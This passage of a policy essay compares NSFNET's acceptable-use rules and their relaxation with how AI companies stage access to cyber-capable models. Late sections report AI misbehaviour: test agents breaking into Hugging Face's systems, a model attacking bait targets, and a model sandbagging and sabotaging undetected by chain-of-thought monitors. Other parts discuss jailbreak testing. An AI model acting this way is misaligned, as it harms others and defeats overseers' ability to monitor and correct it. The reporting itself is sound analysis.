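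There is good evidence that the NSF wanted unrestricted alternatives. A federal plan of May 1989, which Kahin quotes, called for building the next research networks so that "industry will then be able to supplant the government". In 1990, Wolff suggested moving email off the subsidized backbone to encourage private companies to build a national mail network, which is the most direct sign that he saw a restriction as a way to create a market. When he agreed in April 1991 that commercial exchanges could make NSFNET unnecessary, he added, "I call it privatization." He testified in 1992 that the NSF had hoped to give its backbone money to regional networks so that they could buy service on the open market, but the networks had said they were not ready.

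The documents indicate that by 1990 the NSF's networking division understood that restrictions would send business to private networks and regarded this as a success. They do not prove that the NSF wrote the AUP to create competitors. The agency gave legal reasons for the rule, and Wolff noted that UUNET was older than NSFNET. Although the AUP helped private providers, the NSF's free backbone took research customers away from them.

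### How AI companies enforce their restrictions

An AI company that sells access through an API can enforce its rules more closely than Merit could, because its software can read every request. But it still starts by filtering traffic by origin, as the NSFNET filter did. In July 2024, OpenAI started blocking API traffic from countries where it does not offer service, including China. People can get around this block by sending their requests through another country.

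Identity checks are harder to get around. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced verification for organizations that want to use some of its more advanced models through the API. Someone at the organization must present a government-issued ID, which can be used to verify only one organization every 90 days. Regional networks had only asked for a research purpose and accepted the answer. The ID requirement also makes it harder for a customer to return under a new name after OpenAI closes an account.

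Companies then monitor what customers do. In early 2025 Anthropic published tests of classifiers, smaller models that check requests and answers for forbidden content. It tried 10,000 computer-written prompts meant to trick a Claude model into giving dangerous help. Without the classifiers, 86 percent succeeded. With them, 4.4 percent did, or about 440 prompts, and an attacker who can keep trying may need only one. The version tested increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and required about 24 percent more computing. Merit had no comparable tool and could not have used one on private email without an outcry.

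The last step is to close accounts. Anthropic reported that in the second half of 2025 it banned 1.45 million accounts, received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 of the bans. OpenAI, which counts organized campaigns instead, said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024. Nobody could offer this much data about NSFNET, but these figures do not measure how much misuse takes place. They leave out the accounts that a company failed to notice, and one person can open hundreds of accounts.

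In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China. They allegedly used the answers to train their own models. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, so a single account may have looked like an ordinary customer's. Anthropic found the pattern by comparing many accounts, after the developers had obtained the answers.

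Poulsen's complaint applies here too. A Chinese-owned firm that discloses its ownership loses access to Claude, while one that hides it may keep its account. But lying is riskier than it was on NSFNET, because Anthropic can check what customers say about themselves against how they use the model.

### Open-weight and rival models

Better enforcement of one company's rules does not help much if people can get an equivalent model elsewhere. An attacker who finds an equally capable model without safeguards defeats the restriction, whereas a business that moved its traffic from the backbone to PSINet did what the NSF's policy intended.

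This contrast holds only for restrictions meant to prevent hazards. If a company limits heavy users because it lacks computing power, a customer who switches to an open-weight model eases the shortage, much as commercial networks relieved the NSF.

How long a restriction on a hazardous model can work therefore depends partly on how far the alternatives lag behind it. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in November 2024 that the best open-weight models had taken 5 to 22 months to match the best closed models on various tests. In October 2025 it combined many tests into one index and found an average lag of about three months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated the gap at four to eight months in December 2025. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its American counterpart, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight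 model, was about eight months behind the frontier.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, which makes the gap look smaller, and the American center included some unpublished tests. All these estimates also describe general ability, but an open-weight model might be three months behind in mathematics and a year behind in finding security flaws, or the other way round. An estimate that starts from a model's public release also leaves out any time its developer spent using it privately.

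Rival companies can be much closer behind. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organizations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later, on 23 April, and the UK institute found that it performed at a similar level on cyberattack tests. OpenAI did not release the weights and kept safeguards on the model, so GPT-5.5 was not a fully unrestricted alternative. But after its release, keeping this ability from attackers depended on OpenAI's safeguards as well as Anthropic's limits on access.

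### What a head start is worth

A temporary restriction can still be useful if defenders use the time. Suppose a new model can find a certain set of software flaws, and its developer gives it first to the people who maintain the software. If they fix 20 percent of the remaining flaws each month, 80 percent are left after one month, 64 percent after two, and a share of 0.8^*t* after *t* months.

With a six-month head start, about 26 percent of the flaws (0.8^6) remain when attackers get an equivalent model. With three months, about 51 percent (0.8^3) remain, so halving the head start roughly doubles the number of flaws that attackers can use. With only the sixteen days between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, about 89 percent would remain.

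The 20 percent is only an illustration, but two studies from 2024 measured how quickly organizations fix flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to use. Verizon found in its yearly report on data breaches that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of them once a fix was available. Bitsight, a company that scans systems from the outside, found a median of 174 days. If each group had worked at a constant rate, the results would be as follows.

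| Source of the rate | Fixed each month | Left after three months | Left after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 20% | 51% | 26% |
| Verizon | 32% | 32% | 10% |
| Bitsight | 11% | 70% | 48% |

The illustrative rate lies between the two measured rates, but the range is wide. A six-month head start looks very good at Verizon's rate and mediocre at Bitsight's.

Verizon's data also show that the patching rate is not constant. If it were, with half the flaws fixed in 55 days, about 1 percent would have remained after a year, but about 8 percent did. Some organizations patch quickly, and others hardly patch at all. The formula therefore underestimates how long the most neglected systems stay unpatched, and a longer head start does little to protect them.

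Both studies measure time from when a fix exists. When a new model discovers a flaw, somebody must first confirm it, then write and test a fix. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said that more than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Admitting defenders also uses up part of the head start. If they receive the model two months into a six-month head start, they have four months to work, and 41 percent of the flaws remain at the illustrative rate.

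If new software each month adds flaws equal to 5 percent of the original stock, the total after six months is about 45 percent of that stock instead of 26, and it never falls below 25 percent however long the restriction lasts. Defenders can lower these figures only by fixing flaws faster or by checking new programs with the model before releasing them.

The most important assumption is that danger falls in proportion to the number of flaws. An attacker usually needs only one way in. If a company's systems contain ten of the flaws, each with an independent 26 percent chance of remaining after six months, the probability that at least one remains is 1 − 0.74^10, or about 95 percent. After three months it would be over 99 percent, so the extra three months make little difference to this company. They matter much more to an organization with one or two serious flaws, or to one that uses the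 time to fix the most dangerous flaws first.

The calculation also depends on how quickly the weakness can be fixed. Software makers can repair a flaw and send the repair to millions of machines. There is no similar repair for people's vulnerability to a new pathogen, and vaccines and better detection can take years to develop. If a model would help someone make a biological weapon, a lead of three to eight months over open-weight alternatives would be too short to complete most of that work.

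## Trial access and step-by-step relaxation

The NSF opened its backbone to business gradually. It began with exceptions for a few commercial email services, then changed the wording of its policy and the way its contractors applied it. In 1992 Congress gave the agency wider legal authority. AI companies widened access to their strongest models in similar steps in 2026, but over months instead of years.

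### MCI Mail and the first exceptions

In 1988 Vinton Cerf, a co-designer of TCP/IP, asked federal officials to let MCI Mail, an email service he had helped build, connect to NSFNET. In *NO "settlements" as part of Internet History*, Cerf (2020) recalled getting permission from the Federal Networking Council, a committee of agencies with research networks, or from its predecessor. MCI made the connection in July 1989.

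Kesan and Shah write in *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us* that the government approved the link for "experimental use" and soon did the same for CompuServe and Sprint. The stated reason was to let researchers write to more people. For example, a chemist on a campus network could send a question to an instrument maker whose only electronic address was at MCI Mail. MCI was already supplying the backbone's circuits, so the first company to get an exception was one of the NSF's partners. In a 2015 exchange with Curran, Cerf called these permissions "some bending of AUP".

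Much of the early work was on addresses. MCI Mail used addresses of several lines, like those on an envelope. Route Fifty's *Remembering MCI Mail* (2007) describes how the team spent days trying to make them work with other email systems.

The link also gave the operators some information about load. Kahin reported that three times as much mail went from the internet to MCI Mail as went the other way. The internet had many free mailing lists that MCI's customers could join, but MCI charged them for each message they sent, which discouraged them from running their own lists. Kahin thought the effect of this imbalance was unclear.

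Nobody appears to have set an end date for the experiment or a test that the services had to pass. In August 1991, two years after the first connection, Wolff, the head of the NSF's networking division, still described the MCI and CompuServe links as experimental. George Jones of Ohio State University replied that CompuServe's link had stopped being an experiment earlier that month, when the company began running it on its own machines and internet connection. The trial had become a permanent service without any formal decision, and apparently without Wolff's knowledge.

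### How the NSF relaxed the rule itself

These exceptions did not change the policy's wording. The interim policy of June 1990 replaced "other scholarly activities" with education and described the network's help as "access to unique resources and the opportunity for collaborative work". A commercial database could plausibly count as a unique resource, although under the guidelines Kahin quoted, the NSF was still supposed to review such services case by case.

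Practice changed more than the policy's wording. Providers had questioned commercial applicants about their research, and Curran recalled that the NSF, Merit or the NSF Network Service Center (a help desk at the company BBN) had done so too. Some months after the new policy, the help desk learned that it could assume a company's connection supported research and education, so applicants no longer had to prove that they qualified.

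In February 1992 the NSF replaced the short statement of purpose with a detailed list of accepted and forbidden uses, which it shortened in June. In *Access to and acceptable use of NREN networks*, Schmalgemeier (1992) told users they could get the new policy by emailing one of Merit's computers.

After his subcommittee's hearing in March 1992, Boucher introduced a bill to remove the policy altogether, but an amendment turned the repeal into a conditional permission. That permission became section 4 of the *Scientific and Advanced-Technology Act of 1992*, a law mainly about training technicians at two-year colleges. The Senate passed the act on 2 October, the House passed it the next day, and it became law on 23 October.

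The section is one sentence long. It authorizes the NSF to support researchers' and educators' access to networks that people may also use "substantially" for other purposes, as long as those uses "will tend to increase the overall capabilities of the networks" to support research and education.

In the statute's test, "authorized" means that the NSF could support mixed networks but did not have to. "Substantially" removed the fear that the agency could allow only a little business traffic. "Tend" let the agency act on a reasonable forecast, and "overall" meant that the effect on the whole network counted. Suppose a bank wanted to connect its branches. Under the June 1992 policy its traffic was unacceptable, because banking is a for-profit activity that no other clause covered. Under the statute, the NSF could support a network that carried the bank's traffic if customers like the bank helped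 pay for faster lines that researchers also used. If the bank paid nothing and slowed the researchers down, the network would fail the test.

The act left the acceptable-use policy in place. Kesan and Shah report that late in 1992 the NSF adopted a more liberal version, which let companies use the network if research and education benefited indirectly. Operators were still filtering traffic under the policy in 1994.

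### Why sources date the opening to 1991, 1992 or 1995

According to the NSF's history website, the agency changed the policy in March 1991 to allow commercial traffic. In 2015 Larry Press pointed out on an internet history mailing list that this contradicted the June 1992 policy, which still restricted such traffic. Curran replied that there had been significant changes in both years.

Sources disagree because they are dating different events.

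| Date | What changed | What remained restricted |
|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | MCI Mail exchanged email with NSFNET | Other commercial services needed their own permission |
| June 1990 to 1991 | The NSF adopted new wording, and staff stopped asking companies to show a research purpose | Purely commercial networks generally could not send traffic over the backbone |
| February and June 1992 | The NSF listed the uses it accepted | For-profit activities outside the list |
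| October 1992 | Congress let the NSF support networks with substantial commercial use | The policy still applied to the NSF's backbone service |
| 30 April 1995 | The NSF retired the backbone | Nothing, because the policy no longer had a network to govern |

The March 1991 date probably refers to the change in practice, because Kahin's November 1990 report already contains the wording that Curran credited with the change.

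For companies that wanted to join the internet, 1991 was the most important year. They could now connect without explaining their research, and ANS got permission to sell commercial service over the lines it shared with the NSF. The legal authority for a mixed network came in 1992. But the NSF continued to restrict business traffic on its own service until that service ended in 1995.

### Early staged releases of AI models

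OpenAI tried staged release with GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, so in February it published the weights of only a small version. It then released larger versions, ending with the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access through an API. Developers had to join a waiting list, which the company dropped in November 2021.

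### From Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave access to eleven outside companies and foundations as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software also got access. They were expected to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. Many of the partners had already had the model for several weeks.

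In *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of this program, Anthropic said it did not plan to offer Mythos Preview to the public, but hoped to offer models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on a less capable model first. ITPro reported that Anthropic tested these safeguards on Claude Opus 4.7, whose hacking abilities it had also tried to reduce.

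Anthropic ran the trial with partners for eight weeks before enlarging it. By 2 June, the roughly 50 original partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it received access to the model. The trial had also shown that defenders could now find flaws much faster than they could confirm, report and repair them, so they needed help with those later steps.

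In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed for general access and knew of no other developer that had them. One week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described the model's safeguards as robust enough.

On 2 June the company had called it a major challenge to make safeguards "both strong and precise enough". It probably accepted a cruder solution rather than solving that problem in seven days, since the safeguards on Fable 5 are deliberately imprecise.

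Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to its Glasswing partners on the same day with the cybersecurity safeguards removed. When classifiers in Fable 5 detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to collect the model's answers to train a rival, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and Anthropic informs the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. But Opus 4.8 handles most requests about biology and chemistry, so a student with a harmless question about proteins will often get the weaker model.

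Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on almost any request. They found none in over 1,000 hours. One outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help planning attacks and writing exploits, and tried 30 publicly known tricks to disguise them. The model complied with none of the requests. The UK AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not prevent all universal jailbreaks and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to detect in time. To help with this, it began keeping 30 days of records of all use of these models, including by business customers.

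One stage of the launch also depended on computing power rather than hazard. Subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, then had to buy credits until Anthropic had enough capacity to include it in subscriptions again. A federal directive interrupted access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and Anthropic later restored it.

The public waited nine weeks for a Mythos-class model with safeguards, while security experts outside the partnership waited about six months for a regular way to get one with fewer safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that at the June launch the company had no clear timeline for a program they could apply to. On 6 October Anthropic introduced an expanded program with three tiers of access, all including its most capable models, and moved the Glasswing partners into a tier for specialized work.

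### OpenAI's tiers for security work

OpenAI admitted more people sooner and sorted them by what they could prove about themselves. It started the program described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) on 5 February with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Teams could ask for an invitation if they needed a more permissive model than the one verified individuals got.

On 14 April, almost ten weeks later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) extended the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI said it was doing so because more capable models were coming. It added a higher tier with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse less and to analyze compiled programs without their source code. At first, only vetted security companies, organizations and researchers could use the model, and OpenAI warned that it might limit access for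 customers whose use it could not see. It also gave the model to American and British government institutes to test its abilities and safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's release with that of Mythos Preview, which roughly 40 organizations had.

On 7 May OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber and explained its three levels of access with an example. A user asks for a program that exploits a publicly known flaw, to check whether a repair works. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and suggests safer checks, while GPT-5.5 with trusted access writes the program and a practice server to run it on. If the user then asks to try the exploit on a live website, the trusted version refuses, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber will build the attack. According to the company's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the third level was meant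 to be more permissive but not much more capable. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to protect their accounts against phishing. The company expected to widen access as its checks on identity, permitted uses and misuse improved.

Access widened again three months later, on 10 August, when OpenAI announced GPT-5.6-Cyber and divided Daybreak, its program for defenders, into two tiers. Members of Daybreak Blue got GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's general model, without its usual separate filters, while members of Daybreak Red got GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95 percent of requests for advanced security work, such as combining several flaws into one attack, compared with 2 percent for the Daybreak Blue version and 1.5 percent for ordinary Sol.

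Daybreak Blue therefore gave its members almost nothing extra for this kind of work. OpenAI had removed the outside filters for them, so the remaining refusals presumably came from the model's own training. A defender who passes an identity check may still need the next tier up to get the useful function.

### The delay and release of GPT-6 Astra

By then OpenAI had slowed work on its next model, Astra. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its framework. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a whole new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company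 paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which the model acted as an agent.

OpenAI had a recent reason for caution. During a cybersecurity test, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not find out until a week later. It then stopped new model training for two weeks while it isolated its test environments and added monitoring.

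On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also reports that, in a test of safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another set of tests, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security system to see whether they would attack those instead. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did.

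The company released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of Daybreak organizations got it first, and paying customers and API developers were to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work and planned to add Daybreak Blue members later. The release came 27 days after OpenAI first suspected that the model was Critical. The company's own judgment that the safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently triggered the release.

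OpenAI did not stage the next version's general release. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported that both models became available to paying users and API developers on the same day, 17 November. They came with stricter cyber safeguards, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reported could hinder some legitimate security research. OpenAI now opens the model to everyone who pays but restricts particular functions. The NSF's policy was similar after 1991, when a company could easily join the network but could not use it for everything.

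### Models that may stay closed

Companies may not be able to keep widening access in this way. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tested it on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build working attacks from known flaws, and it scored 100 percent. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI made a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra got its own code to run far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. These results are for Astra with Daybreak Blue access, not the version ordinary customers use.

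The results do not show that OpenAI should have kept Astra closed, because ordinary customers get it with stricter safeguards. But if OpenAI published the weights, people could remove those safeguards and have roughly the abilities that the company measured. Publishing the weights, which was OpenAI's last step with GPT-2, may no longer be an option for models this capable.

An Axios report of 24 November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), raises doubts about API access as well. It cites more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control even in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed. Others wanted to keep such models internal, sell only narrower products based on them, or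 stop training stronger ones. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

Outsiders cannot check these accounts, because the sources are anonymous and nobody else can test the models. But the employees are better placed than anyone to know, and many of them would profit from a release. They are worried about controlling the model itself, whereas the concern behind Project Glasswing was misuse. A company can deal with misuse by choosing its users, but trustworthy users are not enough if the model itself is hard to control. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a developer's own testing, before any customer had access to the unreleased model involved.

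### What a trial can teach

The MCI Mail link showed that commercial email was useful to researchers and that the network could carry it, but no one learned about spam from the link. "We never thought that something could happen like spam," Cerf told Route Fifty. He attributed this to the high trust among the people who built the system.

The trial could hardly have revealed the problem of mass advertising by email, because MCI charged for each message and knew who its customers were. Sending a million advertisements would have been expensive and easy to trace. These safeguards disappeared as access widened and anyone could set up a free mail server. Cerf thought that charging per message would by then be impossible to enforce, though strong proof of identity might still reduce anonymous mail.

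A trial with vetted partners has the same weakness. Project Glasswing had about 200 member organizations after June. Even if these had been a random sample of all future customers and none had misused the model, 1.5 percent of customers could still be malicious, because a random group of 200 would then contain no malicious member about 5 percent of the time (0.985^200 ≈ 0.05). That would be 15,000 malicious customers in a million. Anthropic actually chose organizations that had good reason to protect software, so their good behavior is almost no evidence of how strangers will behave.

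Developers can reply that they use red-teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers before the release, rather than waiting for malicious customers. Red-teaming finds problems that a friendly trial cannot. The British institute made progress against Fable 5's safeguards, for example, and no ordinary partner would have spent its time trying to defeat them. In a kind of trial that the NSF never had, Anthropic also put new safeguards on Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. This exposed the safeguards to real attackers while a failure would do less harm.

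Red-teaming still covers only part of the gap. After the launch, a thousand attackers can match a 1,000-hour bounty in one hour. Criminals also have more to gain than testers, and they can share what they learn. In the tests for Astra, 8.5 percent of the deceptive requests got past the model's own refusals, and OpenAI relies on separate classifiers to stop those.

Monitoring after release can reduce some of the remaining risks. A developer who keeps records for 30 days can notice an attack spread over many conversations, close the accounts and use the evidence to improve the safeguards. The NSF had no comparable system. But monitoring works only if the developer notices the problem in time, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI failed to do so for a week. Monitoring also detects some kinds of harm only after they have happened.

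Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. One of OpenAI's methods is to read a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reveals less evidence of misbehavior in these notes than GPT-5.6 Sol did. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found that Astra behaved better than Sol overall, and the evidence that it is harder to monitor comes mostly from tests in which people told it to hide what it was doing. Still, OpenAI widened access to a model that was harder to monitor than its predecessor, so a few months without known incidents after the release are weaker evidence of safety than they would have been for Sol.

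## The dispute over who could sell access first

Early access to a restricted system can give a company an advantage over its competitors as well as experience with the system. On NSFNET, the company in the best position was Advanced Network & Services (ANS), a nonprofit that the backbone's operators created in 1990. The NSF let ANS seek commercial customers while the acceptable-use policy (AUP) still kept its competitors' business traffic off the backbone.

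### The letter of September 1990

Merit, IBM and MCI told Wolff on 28 June 1990 that they were forming a nonprofit corporation to run the backbone. Within three weeks, The New York Times reported that other network companies feared the corporation's ties to IBM and MCI. Wolff approved the plan in a letter dated 10 September. According to Kesan and Shah, he also agreed to let the corporation find new customers for the backbone, including businesses, and connect them.

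*Conditions of NSFnet privatization apparently not Enforced* (Cook, 1994) quotes the two conditions set by the letter. Commercial users had to pay at least the full average cost of their connection, the traffic they added and any related support. ANS had to spend that money improving the network, so that the service Merit owed the NSF did not get worse. The NSF and Merit were to agree on a technical way to check this.

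Under the cost rule, commercial customers had to pay a share of the backbone's total cost, not just the cost their traffic added. If the backbone cost $10 million a year and commercial customers sent a tenth of the traffic, they would owe about $1 million, even if carrying that traffic had added only $100,000 to the bills. The other $900,000 would help pay for a network that researchers also used.

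The partners announced ANS a week after the letter, with Senator Al Gore's public support. Neither they nor the NSF announced the permission to seek commercial customers. In *my testimony, House Subcomm. on Science (long)*, Schrader (1992) recalled that ANS's president told a Harvard workshop that November, "in essence, we have privatized the NSFNet", and that few people in the room understood him. He meant that the NSF no longer paid a contractor to run the agency's own network and now bought service on a network that ANS owned. By Wolff's definition, this was only partial privatization, because the subsidy continued.

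### Two networks on the same circuits

ANS owned the equipment for the new 45 Mbit/s backbone and leased the circuits from MCI and others. It treated this one set of lines as two networks: NSFNET, the service that the NSF bought through Merit, and ANSNet, the service that ANS sold to everyone else. Wolff explained in April 1991 that the two shared a physical plant but were "logically distinct", so each could have its own use policy. A bank could send a payroll file down the same line as a physicist's data without breaking any rule, because the file was on ANSNet. But congestion on ANSNet would also slow NSFNET.

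As a nonprofit, ANS could not yet sell commercial service itself. On 30 May 1991 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, ANS CO+RE Systems ("commercial plus research"), which signed its first commercial customer in September. Part of the money from commercial traffic was to go into a pool for improving regional networks.

Only the subsidiary, ANS CO+RE, could send commercial traffic through the backbone to the regional networks that served most universities. In *NSF/ANS Chronology*, Schrader (1991) wrote that ANS was urging large companies to connect directly to the backbone with no risk of breaking the AUP, a promise that only ANS could make. He added that ANS charged regional networks up to twice as much for commercial traffic as for academic traffic. Schrader ran PSI and admitted that he saw these events as an outsider and had chosen some loaded words.

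ANS, the NSF's own backbone contractor, also competed with the regional networks that the NSF was paying to build up. Kesan and Shah report that ANS openly expected to draw most of its customers from those networks. Its first customer, North Carolina's state network, had previously been a customer of the regional network SURAnet.

### How the permission became public

The agreements became public in December 1991, fifteen months after the letter, when a competitor asked the NSF for copies. According to Schrader, ANS had already accidentally told him about the permission while trying to explain the pool for regional networks.

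The arrangement was partly public before then. Wolff's remark about distinct networks was on a public mailing list by April 1991, and the trade press covered ANS CO+RE in June, so outsiders could see that ANS was preparing to carry commercial traffic. But without the letter, they could not know what ANS had promised in return, and a competitor could not ask for the same terms.

### The quarrel over CIX's terms

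The members of the Commercial Internet Exchange (CIX) asked ANS to join. ANS refused the standard terms, which did not let members charge one another for traffic, because its plan depended on such charges. Kesan and Shah date the refusal to late 1991, although the message they cite, by CIX's chairman Mitchell Kapor, is from June.

Some consider ANS's refusal to connect to CIX rational, because connecting would have exposed ANS to competition from PSI and CERFnet and pushed down the price of commercial service. ANS gave way in June 1992, three months after a congressional hearing, and connected to CIX for a "provisional period". In February 1994, ANS CO+RE announced that it would become a full member.

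Kesan and Shah conclude that ANS greatly impeded competition for almost four years, which is probably an overestimate. ANS CO+RE became a full member of CIX 41 months after Wolff's letter. It had no commercial customers during the first 12 of those months, and it was exchanging traffic with CIX's members during the last 20. That leaves about nine months in which ANS sold commercial service and refused to exchange any traffic with them. But the provisional link covered only ANS CO+RE's own sites. Kesan and Shah write that competitors didn't get commercial access to the rest of NSFNET until 1994, so the delay was much longer than nine months for anyone who wanted to sell to universities.

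### The hearing of March 1992

Boucher's subcommittee heard both sides on 12 March 1992. Schrader made the broadest attack, saying the NSF had privatized a federal resource without notice or competition. A trade newsletter had already quoted him comparing this to "giving a federal park to K-mart".

He also described the close ties between the parties. Douglas Van Houweling chaired the boards of Merit, ANS and ANS CO+RE, and so had an interest on both sides of the subcontract. Merit passed all its work on the backbone to ANS, which passed some of it back to Merit. Three people linked to ANS sat on the council that advised federal agencies on networking, while no competing provider had a seat. According to Schrader, the NSF had paid in full for the 45 Mbit/s backbone for fifteen months although less than half of it worked beyond test mode, and nobody was independent enough to withhold payment.

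Kapor was milder, calling the arrangement well-intentioned and noting that little was known in 1990 about how the commercial market would develop. But he wanted ANS's double role brought to "an orderly, but rapid, close", and he blamed much of the bad publicity on the lack of public comment.

Wolff argued in defense, in the hearing record of Habermann and colleagues, that the backbone now carried more than fifty times its August 1988 traffic for only twice the money first planned. He acknowledged that ANS was in "an especially sensitive position" because the NSF was indirectly its customer. The agency had therefore arranged for Merit to check that private traffic did not harm NSFNET's service. He also reported that an expert panel had rated Merit's work "excellent". That panel met eighteen months into the agreement, before ANS existed, so its rating was not evidence against Schrader's complaints.

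Wolff listed many workshops and meetings at which the NSF had consulted the industry about the next contract, for which the agency planned to choose at least two providers. His prepared statement did not explain why the NSF had kept quiet about the permission it gave in 1990.

Others defended the NSF on principle. Michael Roberts, who spoke for a group of 48 universities, said that no federal agency had a duty to guarantee a private firm's entry into a market. This is a better answer to a company that wants a contract than to Schrader, who wanted the NSF either to withdraw ANS's special right or to give other carriers the same one. Representative Bob Traxler, whose subcommittee controlled the NSF's budget, was from Michigan, Merit's home state. He said the network had fostered commercial opportunities rather than impeding them.

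Schrader's company had also grown out of a publicly funded network. According to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Closeout Memorandum* (2021), NYSERNet, New York's regional network, began with the help of an NSF grant in 1986. In 1989 several of its staff left to form PSINet, and NYSERNet exchanged its network infrastructure for ownership of the new company. Van Houweling, by contrast, testified that ANS had received no government assets. PSI's origins show that hardly anyone in this market had started without public money, but they do not weaken the case against an exclusive right, which PSI never had.

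### Who subsidized the backbone

ANS's main defense was that its side had paid for most of the network. Van Houweling told the subcommittee that Merit and its partners put in more than four dollars for every dollar from the NSF. Gordon Cook, an independent reporter, checked a more modest claim, that ANS contributed twice as much as the NSF, against ANS's tax-exemption filings. Kesan and Shah report that he found ANS contributed 4 percent more than the government on the most generous reading, and made a profit from NSFNET on a stricter one.

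| Source | Other contributions per NSF dollar | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Merit's proposal, 1987 | More than $2.00 | Promised over five years, including Michigan's share |
| Kahin's estimate, 1990 | More than $2.30 | One year's costs, including Michigan's share |
| Van Houweling, 1992 | More than $4.00 | Merit and its partners |
| Cook, generous reading | $1.04 | ANS alone |
| Cook, stricter reading | Nothing | ANS alone |

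Some of these figures may be compatible. Schrader said the NSF's payments rose from $4 million to $10 million a year with the upgrade to 45 Mbit/s, so the partners' share could have been large before ANS took over and much smaller afterwards. Van Houweling's figure is still hard to reconcile with the others.

The answer also depends on how one values the partners' gifts. Schrader claimed that IBM's equipment for the 1988 backbone was counted at about $100,000 per site, when commercial equipment would have cost $25,000. Even if he was right, the difference across 13 sites is just under $1 million of the more than $28 million the partners had promised, so it explains very little of the dispute. Most of the contribution must have been in other things, such as MCI's discounts on circuits, whose value depends on what MCI would otherwise have charged.

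If Van Houweling's figure was correct, ANS had a good argument for earning something back from lines it had largely paid for. But the NSF could not know whether the exclusive right was a fair return without learning what other companies would have paid for it, which an open competition would have shown.

### What the Inspector General found

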